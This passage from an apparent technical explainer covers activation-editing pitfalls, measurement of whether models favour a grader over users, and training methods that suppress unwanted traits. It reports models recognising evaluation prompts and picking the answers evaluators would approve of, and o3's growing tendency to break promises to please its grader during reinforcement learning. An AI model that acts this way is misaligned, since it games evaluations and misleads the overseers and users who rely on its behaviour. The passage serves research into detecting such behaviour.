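Shifting activations can also produce the expected behaviour for the wrong reason. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, using a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. Its activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now answers "A", as intended.

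But that answer comes entirely from a unit that computes

max(0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄)

where *h*₁ to *h*₄ are the four activations. The unit outputs 0.5 for the edited case and 0 for all four natural ones. The edit worked through a route that the network never uses on real inputs, so it tells the experimenter little about how the network normally recognises class A.

A common safeguard is to check that edited activations resemble natural ones. For its edits to Gemma 3, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports cosines above 0.99 with the original activations and lengths between 0.91 and 1.10 times the original, both within the natural range. This check rules out gross disruption, but an edit can pass it and still work through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary prompts. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted extra pathways in four language models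 that stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so they knew which successful edits depended on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", they tried to identify those edits by their distance from the nearest natural activations. This method scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, because the edits that depended on the planted pathways tended to lie closer to natural activations than the others.

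Their alternative is to repeat the edit while keeping each later unit within the range it shows in natural runs that give the same answer. If the effect disappears, it depended on unnatural activity. This test scored 0.82 or more when individual units left their usual range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of units was unusual.

The danger is greatest when an algorithm searches for any edit that changes the answer. In the pronoun task, when the planted pathways pushed individual units out of range, 81% to 100% of the successful edits found by one such search went through those pathways. The same kind of unnatural activity explained at most 0.8% of successful edits in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, but about 30% in one test of Qwen2.5-7B, where the search had to avoid the directions that normally carry the answer. A direction measured from natural activations, as in step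 2, is probably safer than one found by searching for an effect, though Grant and colleagues' example shows that it can have the same problem.

For coin and wall, edits can also be checked against real conflict screens. After an edit removes the wall from a screen that shows both cues, the activations should look like those for a real screen with only the coin, and the agent should behave the same way.

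### Teaching the model that two goals differ

It is harder to find inputs where pleasing the grader conflicts with serving users, because a good grader rewards what users want. Stating the conflict in the prompt doesn't work well. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognised such prompts as tests and chose the side they thought the evaluators would approve of.

The contrastive beliefs method changes what the model believes by training copies of it on the paired sets of invented documents used to test o3's honesty. Each copy trains on about 20 million tokens of articles, memos and other documents, which describe what people and graders prefer but never show an AI acting on those preferences. Usually the grader and the other party, such as users, disagree only about coding style, for example whether to use single or double quotation marks.

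An earlier version, which taught the model about one party at a time, failed. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law favoured a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. This resembles overlapping directions, where a shift along one cue also moves the other. Giving the two parties opposite preferences is like shifting along the difference direction.

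The researchers score the result in log-odds, because a habit that is already near 0% or 100% can't change much in percentage points. If *R*₁ is how often the model shows a behaviour when the grader favours it and the other party opposes it, and *R*₂ is how often it does so when the preferences are swapped, the score is

Δ = log[*R*₁/(1 − *R*₁)] − log[*R*₂/(1 − *R*₂)]

A positive score means the model sides with the grader. By this measure, the gap in promise-breaking between the two copies of o3 grew from about 0.75 to 4.2 between early and late reinforcement learning.

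To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users instead appeared to favour the grader slightly. The training may be at fault rather than the measurement, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and this version had learned its role least well. In the o3 run, the score rose for comparisons that involved the grader but changed little for those between users, leadership and European law, so the later models weren't simply more responsive to every new belief.

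A score near zero is harder to interpret, because the model may not favour the grader or it may not have recalled the documents during the task. The researchers had to revise their training recipe many times before it worked reliably, and recall stayed low in some environments. More capable models might also notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

### Training without the unwanted cue

If a test shows that the model represents the cues separately but follows the wrong one, developers can try to use that separation. Last-layer retraining, pathway-separated guidance and task scrubbing all do this, but researchers used conflict inputs to fit or tune each of them. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, needs no conflict inputs in the task data. It removes the unwanted concept's directions from the activations during fine-tuning and restores them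 afterwards.

The overlapping directions from the earlier example show why this could work. Suppose a linear classifier starts with zero weights and learns from frozen features, and every training screen shows both cues or neither. If we remove nothing, the classifier learns along *u* + *v* and gives the coin and the wall equal weight. If we remove the wall direction, the activations for a screen with both cues change from *u* + *v* to *u* − 0.8*v*, so the classifier can learn only along that direction. Because this direction is at right angles to *v*, the classifier gives all the weight to the coin and none to the wall when we restore the full activations, even though the training data never separated the two.

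The classifier has to learn from a signal of length only 0.6, and no signal would be left if the cues shared a single direction. A real network is also harder to constrain, because fine-tuning may find other directions that carry information about the wall.

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested the method on language models whose training answers showed a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one case, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. They wanted it to learn to answer in French without becoming harmful in general.

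The original method finds candidate directions by comparing activations before and after fine-tuning on the task. A person or another model then picks out the unwanted ones. Riché and colleagues instead compared activations with and without a low-rank adapter trained on other data that showed only the unwanted trait. They took the five main directions of difference at each of three layers and had a language model judge which ones represented the trait.

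Inoculation prompting and preventative steering do the opposite of concept ablation by supplying the unwanted trait during training, which reduces the pressure on the model to learn it. Inoculation prompting asks for the trait in the prompt, while preventative steering adds the trait's direction to the activations. Over nine combinations of model and traits, both methods gave a better average trade-off than concept ablation between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one. Concept ablation did slightly better than inoculation prompting in three cases where a prompt couldn't bring out the unwanted trait. Results varied widely between cases.

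Riché and colleagues' own method also supplies the trait, using an adapter that is attached during training and discarded afterwards. In the test closest to perfectly co-occurring cues, every training answer was in French but written in a cipher, so the model never saw an ordinary French word. With the adapter attached during training, the model learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher. An adapter with random weights of the same overall size had no such benefit across the nine cases. An adapter for an unrelated trait somewhat weakened both the wanted and the unwanted trait, so a wrong-target control is worth running as well as a random one. The method might not transfer directly to the coin and the wall, because they are cues in a model's inputs and it was tested on traits of a model's answers.

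A trait that seems gone may also return under other conditions. After inoculation prompting, prompts that merely resembled the training prompt could bring the unwanted trait back, even if they told the model not to be malicious. In the three cases that the researchers checked for such triggers, the basic version of the adapter added none.
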